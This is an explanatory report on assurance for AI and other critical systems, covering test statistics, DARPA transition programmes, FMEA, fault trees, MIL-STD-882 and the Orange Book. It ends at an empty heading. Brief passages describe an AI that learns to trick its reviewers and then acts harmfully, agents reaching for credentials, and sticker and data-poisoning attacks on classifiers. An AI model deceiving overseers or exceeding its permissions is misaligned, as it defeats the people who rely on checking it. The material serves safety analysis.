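# Shared requirements and tools for high-assurance AI, and how defence research reaches industry

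## High assurance and the ways government research reaches industry

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, based on evidence that others can examine. High assurance is assurance strong enough for flight controls, reactor protection or weapons, where a failure or an attack could do grave harm. It usually takes more than testing. Governments have sought it for ordinary software for decades and now seek it for artificial intelligence. They write common requirements, pay for tools that test systems or prove that they have certain properties, and try to find customers for those tools. In the United States, much of this work comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military.

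An unmanned supply truck, for example, might have a camera that feeds an image classifier, a program that has learned from labelled photographs to report whether a person is on the road ahead. When the classifier reports a person, a separate controller applies the brakes. A programmer wrote the controller's code line by line, but the classifier is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules.

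### Claims, requirements and proofs

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines assurance in *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) as "the grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. So assurance applies to a specific claim, such as that the truck stops for people, and not to the truck in general.

That claim is too vague to check. A requirement states what a system or its developer must do, precisely enough to be checked. For example, a requirement might be that, in daylight on paved roads, the classifier misses a person within 50 metres in at most one in a million encounters. NIST wants every requirement to come with a method for verifying it. If truck makers and buyers agree on that figure and how to measure it, and publish both, they have a technical standard. The standard is voluntary until a law or contract makes it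 binding.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets stated requirements. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* distinguishes assessors by their interest in the sale. The maker can declare conformity itself, the purchaser can run its own tests, or an independent body can assess the product. Governments also have a role where regulation is involved.

A specification is a precise description of the behaviour a system is supposed to have. For the controller, an engineer can specify in a formal language that the brake command goes out within 50 milliseconds whenever the classifier reports a person. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that the code meets this specification for every possible input. Engineers can't do the same for the classifier, because nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a person looks like, which is why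 its makers trained it. Sandeep Neema, a DARPA programme manager, wrote in his slides for ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), a panel run by a security laboratory at the University of Maryland: "Data is the specification!" Engineers can still prove narrower things, for instance that no change below a certain size to one particular photograph alters the classifier's answer, but such a proof covers only that photograph. A proof about the controller also doesn't protect a pedestrian whom the classifier has missed.

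### How much testing can show

Suppose the maker stages n separate encounters with people and the classifier spots every one. If its true miss rate is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, takes the rule from the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983 as a warning against calling an operation safe because nobody had yet died of it. For the truck, a bound of one in a million requires about three million encounters without a miss. If there is a single miss, it requires about 4.7 million.

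It is also hard to complete a test with no misses. A classifier that misses one person in a million has a 5% chance of getting through three million encounters without a miss. One twice as good has a 22% chance, and one ten times as good has a 74% chance. To have a good chance of passing, a maker therefore needs a system far better than it claims to have. Test planners have to limit the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) works out test sizes for AI systems on that basis.

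Whether this much testing is practical depends on the reliability target. The assessors of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), 99% confidence that a system meets that target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, which is laborious but possible. Testing is far less practical when the target is based on road deaths. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that human drivers have about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. It multiplies that distance by 2.99 to 9.21, depending on the confidence required, which gives between 750 million and 2.3 billion kilometres of driving without a death.

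The truck's maker can't count every camera frame as a separate trial. A camera at 30 frames a second collects three million frames in 28 hours, but the formula counts independent trials, and frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same pedestrian in the same light. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who cannot rule out dependence between test results may learn very little from a long record without failures. Each success does add confidence if there is separate evidence that the system might contain no faults at all. A proof about the controller is evidence of that sort, but it is hard to imagine anyone believing that the classifier has no faults.

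The bound also assumes that the tests resemble use. Suppose snow makes up 1% of the truck's working life, nobody tested in snow, and the classifier misses one person in a thousand there. Snow alone then produces one miss per 100,000 encounters overall, ten times the bound, and the three million clean encounters could not have revealed this. The old results may also no longer apply after the camera is replaced or the model is retrained. Developers can also make the tests unrepresentative by tuning their systems to pass, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) allows for.

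The assumption fails when someone attacks the system. Random tests estimate how often a classifier will be fooled by pictures it encounters on the road by chance. Even if only one picture in a billion would fool it, an attacker who finds that picture can print it on a sticker, and the miss rate wherever the sticker is placed will be 100%. Hava Siegelmann, a former DARPA manager on the same 2021 panel, showed how stickers too small for people to notice could mislead a classifier, and how a few doctored images in the training set could corrupt it before delivery. She reported that many defences had failed against new attacks. Testers should hire their own attackers, but a failed attack is weak evidence that the next attacker will fail too. NIST notes that testing demonstrates "the presence but not the absence of errors".

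### Why buyers may get too little of it

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two trucks. One maker spent a year gathering evidence about its classifier, and the other gathered none. The trucks behave alike on a test drive because the failures are too rare to show up, so the buyer has no reason to pay more for the first truck, and its maker doesn't recover what it spent on the evidence. NIST uses the term "veneer security" for protective functions provided without assurance. It also counts compliance as a form of veneer and warns against relying on compliance alone.

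Even if buyers could see the difference, a maker would spend too little on assurance, because much of the benefit goes to other people. A pedestrian who avoids injury because a product is safer pays its maker nothing, and if the maker publishes a good test method, its competitors use it for free.

This argument doesn't establish how large the shortfall is, and lawsuits, insurers, reputation, and large customers who can demand evidence before they sign all work against it. The US military is about as large a customer as exists, and it bears many of the consequences itself. DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), a briefing for would-be contractors, put the direct annual cost of cybersecurity to the Defense Department at $6.6 billion. Yet DARPA still describes broad adoption of its formal-methods tools, which are built on mathematical specification and proof, as something the department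 needs and does not have. Unpaid benefits to strangers therefore can't fully explain the shortfall there. Scarce expertise probably matters too, and so does expense. NIST observes that cost and complexity typically limit formal methods to projects that need the very highest assurance.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the problems in Britain's market for independent AI assurance. Buyers who cannot judge a classifier may be no better at judging the firm that audits it.

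### What a public programme can do about it

Governments have six main channels: written criteria, contract conditions, tested demonstrations, open software, prizes and support for a market.

Written criteria give buyers and sellers a shared scale. The Orange Book, the Pentagon's 1980s rating scheme for computer security, tried to provide one. Such criteria are inexpensive, but they bind nobody unless a contract requires them. When NIST first issued its engineering guide, the trade news site MeriTalk reported that buyers could in theory ask vendors whether they had followed it. Under a contract with such a requirement, the army would refuse delivery of the truck without evidence for the one-in-a-million figure. The danger is that suppliers learn to produce the paperwork and do little else.

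Demonstrations help buyers see what they are paying for. DARPA's HACMS programme did this with vehicles whose critical software had mathematical proofs. In its later Capstone programme, DARPA and the armed services share the cost of projects on working military platforms. Each project lasts about 24 months, and DARPA wants to learn how much resilience the tools add and how much money, time and expertise they require. The first project involved the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone. According to MeriTalk, DARPA also offers funding for red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to assess systems before and after engineers apply the formal methods. Sceptical buyers can learn much more from comparing these assessments than from a certificate.

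With open software, the government pays for a tool once and anyone may use it for free, but this does not settle who will fix the bugs. With a prize, the sponsor sets a goal and lets the entrants choose the method. The sponsor pays for a result on the day of the competition, and the winning team can then disband.

Governments can support a market by giving grants to suppliers or by guaranteeing them a first customer. Britain's AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) lists at £11 million, pays for the development of new assurance methods. The Pentagon has a much bigger fund, which buys the first production run of fully developed products for $10 million to $50 million each. Its total awards passed $2 billion in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Makes Final FY 2026 APFIT Awards, Surpasses $2B in Awards*, and it has begun to accept software-only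 products. It could serve as a model for buying assurance tools, but it is hardly a market for them yet, since its purchases so far have been products such as drones, navigation kits and protective suits.

### From finished project to product

A research project typically ends with a prototype, some papers and a team whose funding has run out. Turning the prototype into a product also takes a manual, a price and a support desk that will still be staffed in five years. People in the trade call this gap the valley of death. DARPA's own list of reasons projects fail at this stage includes lack of money, missed deadlines, supply problems and disputes over intellectual property. When a research result does move into regular use by an agency or a company, the move is called transition.

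It is hard to establish how often the results of DARPA's projects come into use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 150 programmes that DARPA completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO concluded that it could not give a reliable transition rate because DARPA defined and tracked transition inconsistently. GAO also studied ten programmes closely and found that the most important factors were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally evident when a programme began. ExecutiveGov, another trade site, lists active collaboration with likely users among the other factors. Ten cases are few, but the finding fits the argument about markets, since a good prototype may not create demand that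 was missing at the start.

GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and left it to programme managers with little relevant training. GAO recommended regular reviews of transition plans, more training and wider release of technical data from finished programmes. The Defense Department declined to act on any of the three recommendations, and GAO closed them as not implemented.

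DARPA built up a commercial arm. At the 2024 briefing, its staff described a "value-expectation gap" between DARPA's researchers, who care most about the technology, then the military mission, then the contribution to research, and investors, who look first at the team and the business model. The agency's main remedy is the Embedded Entrepreneur Initiative. A programme manager nominates a research team, a senior commercial adviser reviews it, and DARPA pays for an experienced business person to join the team for one or two years and work out who would buy the technology and how to sell it. The team also gets mentors and introductions to American investors. DARPA (2021) put the average funding at $250,000 per team. DARPA later raised the figure to $310,000 and set a goal of 150 teams in five years. The current call for proposals, open until 30 April 2027, generally caps funding at $350,000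 per team, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA opens solicitation to commercialize agency-funded defense technologies*.

DARPA also uses five regional accelerators, special teams for high-priority programmes, and contracts for a "minimum viable product", a first version simple enough to build quickly and good enough to sell. Part of the aim is to keep investors from hostile countries out of the companies it has funded.

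The scorecard in DARPA's *Commercial Strategy Office* shows that companies have raised $1.24 billion of private capital in 146 funding rounds since 2018. DARPA (2024) had earlier claimed more than $1 billion "since 2022", so the starting date is unclear. The scorecard's grand total of about $2.9 billion also includes the prices buyers paid for whole companies, state funds and other government awards. DARPA offers no comparison with similar teams that had no entrepreneur, and good teams might have raised much of the money anyway. The companies whose products it describes make tendon repairs, insect feed and diagnostic tests, which are easier to sell than a proof tool for truck software, for all the reasons above.

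DARPA has set up a separate accelerator for those tools, with seed money for toolmakers and defence contractors that work together. In published remarks at the launch, Kathleen Fisher, then director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, called the tools "tried-and-true technology that is ready for widespread adoption". If she is right, the tools now need customers. An embedded entrepreneur can look for customers but cannot create a requirement that makes them buy.

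Capital raised is therefore a poor guide to whether a public programme made any system more dependable. A more useful assessment covers what the sponsor required and whether anyone could check that it was met, what the teams built, and what they demonstrated, under which conditions and against which attackers. It also covers who adopted the result, whether they chose it or a contract obliged them to, and who maintained it after the public money stopped.

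## Failure analysis moves from weapons programmes to civil engineering

The engineers who built America's nuclear missiles assessed the risk of an accidental launch by working out how each part could fail and how those failures could combine, because they could not run a million launches to measure it. Two such methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis, are now routine in aircraft, power stations and cars. The Pentagon also wrote a safety standard, MIL-STD-882, on how contractors should judge the hazards found with these methods. Engineers are now trying to apply this work to AI.

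### Working up from the parts

An FMEA is a table in which an engineer lists, for each part, how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what the system would then do, how someone would notice and what could prevent it. For the unmanned supply truck described earlier, one row might cover the camera. A worn seal lets in moisture, the lens fogs up, the classifier labels the road as empty and the truck doesn't brake. A check on image contrast would reveal the fog, and a heater would prevent it. The team then changes the design and fills in the row again.

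Many teams also score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice before it does harm. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, or RPN. Suppose the truck has a brake valve that can stick and a faulty dirt sensor that makes the truck stop for no reason:

Brake valve: 9 × 2 × 3 = 54

Dirt sensor: 3 × 6 × 4 = 72

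A team that works down the list from the highest number deals with the needless stops first, even though the valve could kill someone. The scores are ranks, like places in a race, so a severity of 9 isn't necessarily three times as bad as a severity of 3. Multiplying them also lets a low occurrence score cancel a high severity score. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a research review, reports that machine learning can automate the scoring and make it more consistent, but this doesn't solve the problems caused by multiplying the scores.

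In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a lookup table. The table gives every combination of scores a high, medium or low priority for action, with most weight on severity, then on occurrence, then on detection. Both of the truck's failures get a low priority, so the needless stops no longer outrank the valve failure. The valve failure is rated low despite its severity because its occurrence and detection scores are good. A team that wants to review every potentially fatal failure needs a separate rule.

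Most histories trace FMEA to a US military procedure, MIL-P-1629, dated 9 November 1949. The evidence for that date is thin. In *History of FMEA*, a thread on a quality-management forum, Jimmy123 asked if anyone had ever seen the document. The best-known military version, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), lists predecessors from 1974 and 1977 on its title page, but none from 1949. *FMECA for C4ISR Facilities*, a guide for military command and communications sites, credits NASA with the method instead. NASA opened only in 1958, so the two accounts can't both be right. An origin in the late 1940s is plausible but unconfirmed.

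*Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* divides an FMECA into two steps, an FMEA and then a criticality analysis, which usually ranks the failures by severity and probability. It also calls for analysts to identify all single failure points, meaning parts whose failure alone can bring down the system.

### Working down from the accident

A fault tree starts with one event that must not happen and works down to its possible causes. For the Minuteman nuclear missile, that event was an accidental launch. In slides on the method's history, Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and dates their work for the Air Force to about 1961. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* (1963), a primary source, attributes the idea to a Bell study of launch control dated 15 September 1962, but does not confirm the two names.

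Boeing's plan opens by citing an Air Force contract that requires fault trees, which explains why so many companies took up the method at once. Seven companies, including Boeing, Sylvania and Thiokol, had to analyse the equipment they supplied, and an integrating contractor combined the results. The companies met every month and delivered updated trees every quarter. They used the same symbols and ground rules. For example, if normal maintenance would find and repair a failure, everyone assumed that the failure lasted 48 hours. Each company had to extend its branches down to a level where it could substantiate the probabilities.

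Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a later guide for aircraft designers, connects events in the tree through an OR gate when any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and through an AND gate when they must all occur together.

Suppose the top event, T, is that the truck fails to brake for a person. It occurs if the brakes fail (A), or if the camera system misses the person (B) and a separate radar system also misses the person (C). Let the probabilities per encounter be 0.001 for A and 0.01 each for B and C. If all three are independent:

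P(B and C) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

P(T) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011

The truck fails about once in 900 encounters. The brakes account for roughly nine-tenths of that, so better sensors would hardly help.

Now suppose that ice covers both sensors in one encounter in a thousand, and that each sensor also fails with probability 0.009 for reasons of its own. Each still fails about 1% of the time, so separate tests of the camera and the radar would give the same results as before. Together they do much worse:

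P(B and C) ≈ 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

P(T) ≈ 0.001 + 0.0011 ≈ 0.0021

The ice is a common cause of failure. It makes a double sensor failure about eleven times as likely and nearly doubles the risk of the top event. If the sensors always failed together, P(T) would be about 0.011, ten times the original figure, and the radar would add no protection.

Shared causes are less of a problem at an OR gate, where any one failure is enough to cause the accident. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) shows that the total risk there can be lower when failures tend to occur together. If either sensor's failure alone stopped the truck from braking, the probability would be 0.0199 with independent sensors and 0.01 with sensors that always failed together. This dependence lowers the risk by at most a factor of two, whereas at the AND gate it raises the risk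 by a factor of 100.

### The Pentagon's safety standard

Analysts can identify hundreds of hazards this way, and MIL-STD-882 is mainly used to decide which of them are acceptable. McAllister and Turner, in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, trace the standard to a document that the Air Force's ballistic missile division issued in 1962. A specification for aircraft, space systems and electronics followed in 1966. The first edition under the present number, the Department of Defense's *System safety program for systems and associated subsystems and equipment, requirements for* (1969), replaced that specification on 15 July 1969.

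The May 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's *System Safety*, MIL-STD-882E, sorts hazards into four categories of severity and six levels of probability. A hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic, as is one that could cause a loss of $10 million or more. "Improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. A table combines the two ratings into a level of risk. Even an improbable catastrophic hazard counts as a medium risk, so a low probability can't place it among the lowest risks, as it can with a risk priority number (RPN).

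The one-in-a-million threshold has no deep justification. According to McAllister, of the Air Force, and Turner, of the defence contractor Raytheon, a committee chose it. The threshold came from munitions work and was appealing because it seemed unapproachable.

The 2012 edition requires a different method for software. It states that the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data", since most software serves one particular application. This problem is directly relevant to AI. Developers therefore rate how much control the software has over the hardware. If the software acts on its own, leaves no time for safe intervention and could kill someone, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If they don't, the programme must record the risk as high.

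The truck's classifier would fall into this strictest class. Its developers could complete every task on the list and still learn little about why it misses people at dusk, because its behaviour comes from training and not from the code they review. The 2012 edition contains no guidance on machine learning.

The Pentagon has changed how much its standard prescribes. The 2000 edition dropped its predecessor's detailed tasks and specified what contractors had to achieve, leaving the method to them. McAllister and Turner report that people came to see this edition as too watered down, and the 2012 edition restored the tasks. Buyers still have to choose which tasks to require, because if a contract cites the standard without naming any, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory.

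Another revision has been slow to arrive. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) amended the 2012 text, mainly to account for harm to civilians. In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group was considering whether to revise it or to cancel it and adopt a non-government standard. The Department of the Air Force (2026) issued a supplement on 1 May that still refers to 882E.

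### Why civil industries adopted the methods

Aerospace companies worked for military and civil customers at the same time, so they could readily apply methods from weapons programmes to civil projects. SAE International's *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967) gave the industry a published procedure. Boeing took fault trees from Minuteman to its planned supersonic airliner and then to other commercial aircraft. In its guide, Boeing claims that the Air Force rated Minuteman the safest missile of its type and partly credits the trees, but it offers no comparison with a similar programme that did not use them. Regulation gave the whole industry a lasting reason to analyse failures. Since 1970, US airworthiness rules have required makers of large aircraft to show that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing are extremely improbable.

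In nuclear power, the regulator did much of the early work itself. Its Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees to estimate the chance of a serious accident at an American plant. Critics objected that the study understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had found that small leaks and human error could matter more than the large pipe breaks on which designers had concentrated. The accident revived interest in the method, and in 1988 the regulator asked owners to look for vulnerabilities at every plant. Most did so with studies that relied on fault trees.

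Liability seems to have been the car industry's first reason for adopting FMEA. In the usual account, Ford introduced the method in the 1970s after fires and lawsuits over the fuel tank of its Pinto. Customer demand then spread it through the supply chain. In the 1990s Ford, General Motors and Chrysler included FMEA in their joint quality requirements, and a parts maker that wanted their business had to produce the tables. These customers could require the analysis as a condition of sale, as the Air Force had done with Minuteman, but someone buying a single car cannot.

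IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* also lists chemical and pharmaceutical plants among the later users of fault trees, which now have an international standard, IEC 61025. Some of the borrowing has since gone the other way, from civil industry to defence. The Pentagon withdrew *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* in 1998 without replacing it, while civil industry kept using FMEA. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes that military developers borrow from the car industry's functional safety standard, because MIL-STD-882 has little detail on which safeguards suit which level of risk.

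### Using the methods on AI

FMEA is fairly easy to apply to AI, because a team can list failures without knowing how often they occur. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) includes a table that covers AI agents, which are programs that use software tools and act with some independence. The row for unsafe actions lists causes such as ambiguous instructions and excessive permissions, and a warning sign is an attempt to reach passwords or other credentials. Its controls include an independent gate that checks each action before it takes effect. The table has no column for numerical scores.

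Scores for AI systems would often be guesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) considers an AI system that learns in training to trick its human reviewers and later takes harmful actions. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. If severity and difficulty of detection both get the top score of 10, the risk priority number (RPN) is 10 × occurrence × 10. There is no record of similar systems in service on which to base the occurrence score, and each point added to that score raises the RPN by 100.

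A fault tree can give a probability for its top event only if the events below it have probabilities. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) includes a learned detector in the fault tree for an emergency braking system. One event covers random hardware faults, and another covers inadequate performance by the model. The second event's probability is an upper limit, which the analysts derive from the risk allowed for the whole system. This limit gives developers a target, but it is not evidence that a detector meets it.

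For hardware, analysts can often replace the budget with a measurement. Boeing's guide recommends using the operating records of similar systems with the same or similar components. Valves wear out, each a little differently, whereas a classifier doesn't wear out and every truck in a fleet can carry an identical copy with the same blind spots. Whether the classifier fails depends on what is in front of the camera, so a measured failure rate holds only for conditions like those of the test, as the earlier snow example showed.

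Within stated conditions, engineers can measure how often some failures occur. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. The rate per mile driven fell over the period for two companies, Cruise and Pony AI. Waymo's rate also seemed to fall, but its monthly counts varied more than a simple model of random events allows. With margins of error widened to account for this, its trend was indistinguishable from zero.

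These events are much more common than serious crashes, so two years of records could reveal a trend. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that data are a limiting factor for rarer failures. Showing that the truck's classifier fails no more than once in a million encounters would take the three million failure-free encounters calculated earlier.

Redundancy would get around this if failures were independent. Two classifiers that each miss one person in a thousand would then both miss only one in a million, and about 3,000 clean trials of each would support the one-in-a-thousand figure. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested the independence assumption on pairs of AI agents. When both agents ran on the same model, one failed 39.4% of its missions and the other 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both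 failed on 36.3%. The second agent therefore failed on about 92% of the missions that the first agent failed.

The experimenters also ran agents in parallel, so that neither saw the other's output. The agents still failed together, so the cause can't have been one agent passing its mistakes to the next. Using models from different companies reduced the dependence but didn't remove it. These agents failed far more often than anyone would accept in a braking system, so the 92% may not apply to rare failures. Still, the result means that anyone who multiplies two small failure probabilities should have to show that the failures are independent. Pan and colleagues likewise advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence.

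*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) has a more encouraging result. Its agents reported hazard codes for chemicals and then voted, and the vote corrected 36 of the 37 cases in which a single agent was wrong. However, the sample was tiny. One model failed on one of seven substances and another on three, and there is a four-in-seven probability that those failures would not overlap by chance alone.

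An analyst can reasonably assign a failure probability to a learned component if the version is fixed, the operating conditions are stated, the failure rate is high enough to measure by testing, and no attacker is present. Otherwise, the number in the fault tree is a target or an expert's guess, and the analyst should label it as one.

Some researchers prefer to update the probability of failure during use. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, monitor a learned component for signs that conditions no longer match its training data. They feed the result into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes whose probabilities change as evidence arrives, so that the vehicle can become more cautious. They demonstrated the method on a simulated convoy that read traffic signs. *Causal Bayesian Networks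 for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) also favours such networks for automated driving, arguing that a tree is too restrictive to represent the causes involved.

Designers can also reduce the harm without estimating the probability. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects such strategies for systems built on language models, including compartments that stop damage from spreading and designs that fail safely. On the truck, a low speed limit wherever people work on foot would make a missed detection less deadly, however often it happened.

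## The Orange Book and its security classes for commercial computers

Fault trees deal mainly with parts that fail by accident. By the late 1960s the Pentagon also had to worry about people who would look for weaknesses and exploit them, because it wanted to keep secret files on shared computers. In 1983 it responded by publishing the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which set out ranked security classes for commercial computers and was known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. A revised version became a Defense Department standard in 1985 (Chokhani, 1992).

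### One machine, several clearances

Early computers ran one person's job after another, and an agency with secret work could lock the machine in a vault. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, let many people use a computer at once from separate terminals, with their programs and data side by side in its memory. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified cargo and passenger flights, but the same aircraft and crews occasionally flew secret missions. It wanted a time-sharing computer that could hold the details of both kinds of flight while people with no clearance were using it.

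*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) dates the first clear public statement of the problem to a 1967 speech by Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA). Peters said that designers had to treat every user's program as hostile. Some machines on the market could stop one program from overwriting another's memory but not from reading it. He thought a properly designed system would cost perhaps 10% more than a barely acceptable one.

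A Defense Department task force reported in 1970 that existing technology could not safely do what the Airlift Command wanted. Two years later Major Roger Schell of the Air Force commissioned a second panel, which estimated that the lack of systems that could do so cost the Air Force $100 million a year. The panel also reported that "tiger teams" of hired attackers had succeeded every time they tried to bypass a system's security controls. Patching the holes helped little, because the next team found others. Even Multics, a time-sharing system designed with security as a basic goal, had serious weaknesses. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that its testers worried less about any single flaw than about how malicious software could subvert the system's protection from inside.

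Schell knew that one failed attack is little evidence that the next will fail, and he wanted to raise security "above a mere game of wits with an attacker". To do that, evaluators needed something they could check without first thinking of every attack.

### The reference monitor and its rules

The 1972 panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. No program may bypass or tamper with it, and it must be small and simple enough to analyse completely. A security kernel is a small core of the operating system that performs these checks. If the kernel is sound, mistakes in the rest of the operating system can't expose secrets. A demonstration kernel for the Air Force had only about 1,000 instructions.

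The monitor also needs rules to enforce. On most computers the owner of a file decides who else may read it, which is called discretionary access control. Under mandatory access control, the system applies rules that ordinary users cannot waive. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a non-profit research company that advised the Air Force, put such rules into mathematical form in the 1970s. In a simplified version, every program and file has a level, from 0 for unclassified to 3 for top secret:

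A program at level p may read a file at level f only if p ≥ f.

A program that is reading a file at level f may write to a file at level g only if g ≥ f.

Security officers had always applied the first rule, "no read up", to paper documents. The second, "no write down", deals with a danger specific to computers. Suppose an analyst with a top secret clearance runs a useful map program that a spy has written. The program has the analyst's access rights, so it can read her top secret files. Under discretionary control it could then copy them into an unclassified file for the spy to collect. The second rule blocks the copy without anyone having to inspect the map program.

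Bell and LaPadula proved that if a system starts in a secure state and every step obeys the rules, it stays secure. An evaluator can therefore check each kind of step once instead of checking every combination of steps. But the theorem was weaker than it looked. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary system that responds to any request by lowering everything to the lowest security level. He argued that this system satisfies the theorem, because no file is then above any program, even though all the secrets are exposed. Whether this refutes the model is disputed, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. At the least, it is a good reason to examine the definition of security before relying on the proof.

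Practical systems also needed exceptions. A print program that handles top secret and unclassified documents has to write to queues at both levels, so designers exempted it from the second rule and had to show separately that it was trustworthy.

Programs could also communicate without writing to a file. Most systems stop one user from changing a file while another is reading it. A top secret program can exploit this by opening an unclassified file to signal a 1 and leaving it closed to signal a 0. The spy's program reads the signal by trying to write to the file. At ten signals a second, a page of 2,000 characters would take about 27 minutes. Engineers call this a covert channel. They found that they could slow such channels, but removing all of them was infeasible, and trying to do so often made the machine much slower for legitimate users.

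### The classes from D to A1

At first the Air Force and ARPA (now DARPA) funded research and paid contractors to develop secure systems. The Air Force's most ambitious project, a version of Multics with a security kernel, ended in 1976 when its funding ran out. Stephen Walker, who had managed computer security research at ARPA, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and promoted a different arrangement, in which computer companies would build security into their normal products, the government would evaluate those products against published criteria, and agencies would buy the ones that did well.

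Walker wanted to put the evaluators in a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). The NSA's director objected, pounding his desk and threatening to go to the president. The evaluation centre opened inside the NSA in 1981, with Schell as its deputy director.

The Orange Book gave the centre seven security classes. Each includes nearly everything in the class below it, so the table lists only the main additions. The last column totals yearly figures from Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, counting a product again each time evaluators rated a new version.

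| Class | Features added | Evidence added | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Little or no protection | None | – |
| C1 | Login, and users' control over who may use their files | Tests of the security features, manuals and a brief account of the design | 1 |
| C2 | Control down to the individual user, a log of security events, and no leftover data in reused storage | A search for obvious ways round the new controls | 32 |
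| B1 | Classification labels and mandatory access control | A model of the security policy, which may be informal, and an explanation of how the system satisfies it | 28 |
| B2 | Mandatory control over all the system's resources, and a login that other programs can't imitate | A formal policy model, a modular design and a search for covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A full reference monitor, security alarms and safe recovery after a crash | A convincing argument that the design specification fits the model | 5 |
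| A1 | No significant new features | A formal design specification, with proof that it fits the model | 4 |

The centre later published companion guides, which NIST still catalogues. They include a Purple Book on formal verification tools and a Lavender Book on trusted distribution, the delivery of software without tampering.

For an A1 rating, the vendor had to write a mathematical specification of each operation that the trusted part of the system offered. The specification for opening a file, for example, would state that a program can read the file only if the program's security level is at least as high as the file's. The vendor then used a proof tool from the centre's approved list to help show that no operation in the specification could break the policy. This proof covered only the design, so engineers still had to compare the code with the specification by less formal means, and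 they could miss a mistake.

Early drafts had an even higher class, A2, which required proof of the code itself. The authors dropped it because the work was too slow. On one of the few projects that finished such a proof, highly trained specialists verified between two and six lines a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that pace, a program of 50,000 lines would take between 8,000 and 25,000 working days. (Researchers did eventually prove the code of a complete, much smaller kernel, seL4, in 2009.)

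Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, thought that proving a system's design without proving its code was nonsense. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the specification and another wrote the code. Peter Neumann of SRI International, a research institute in California, replied that a proof about the code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong. He added that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, its vendor would be three or four releases ahead.

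The System Development Corporation's early experience supports Boyer and Moore. Its mathematicians wrote the specification while its programmers wrote the code, but the programmers finished first, so the mathematicians derived their specification from the code they were supposed to be checking. The company did better on Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military data network. It taught the programmers the formal notation and had the mathematicians review designs and code, which uncovered problems early. Even so, the team wrote and proved its specifications about three times on average before it got the level of detail right.

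### How evaluations went

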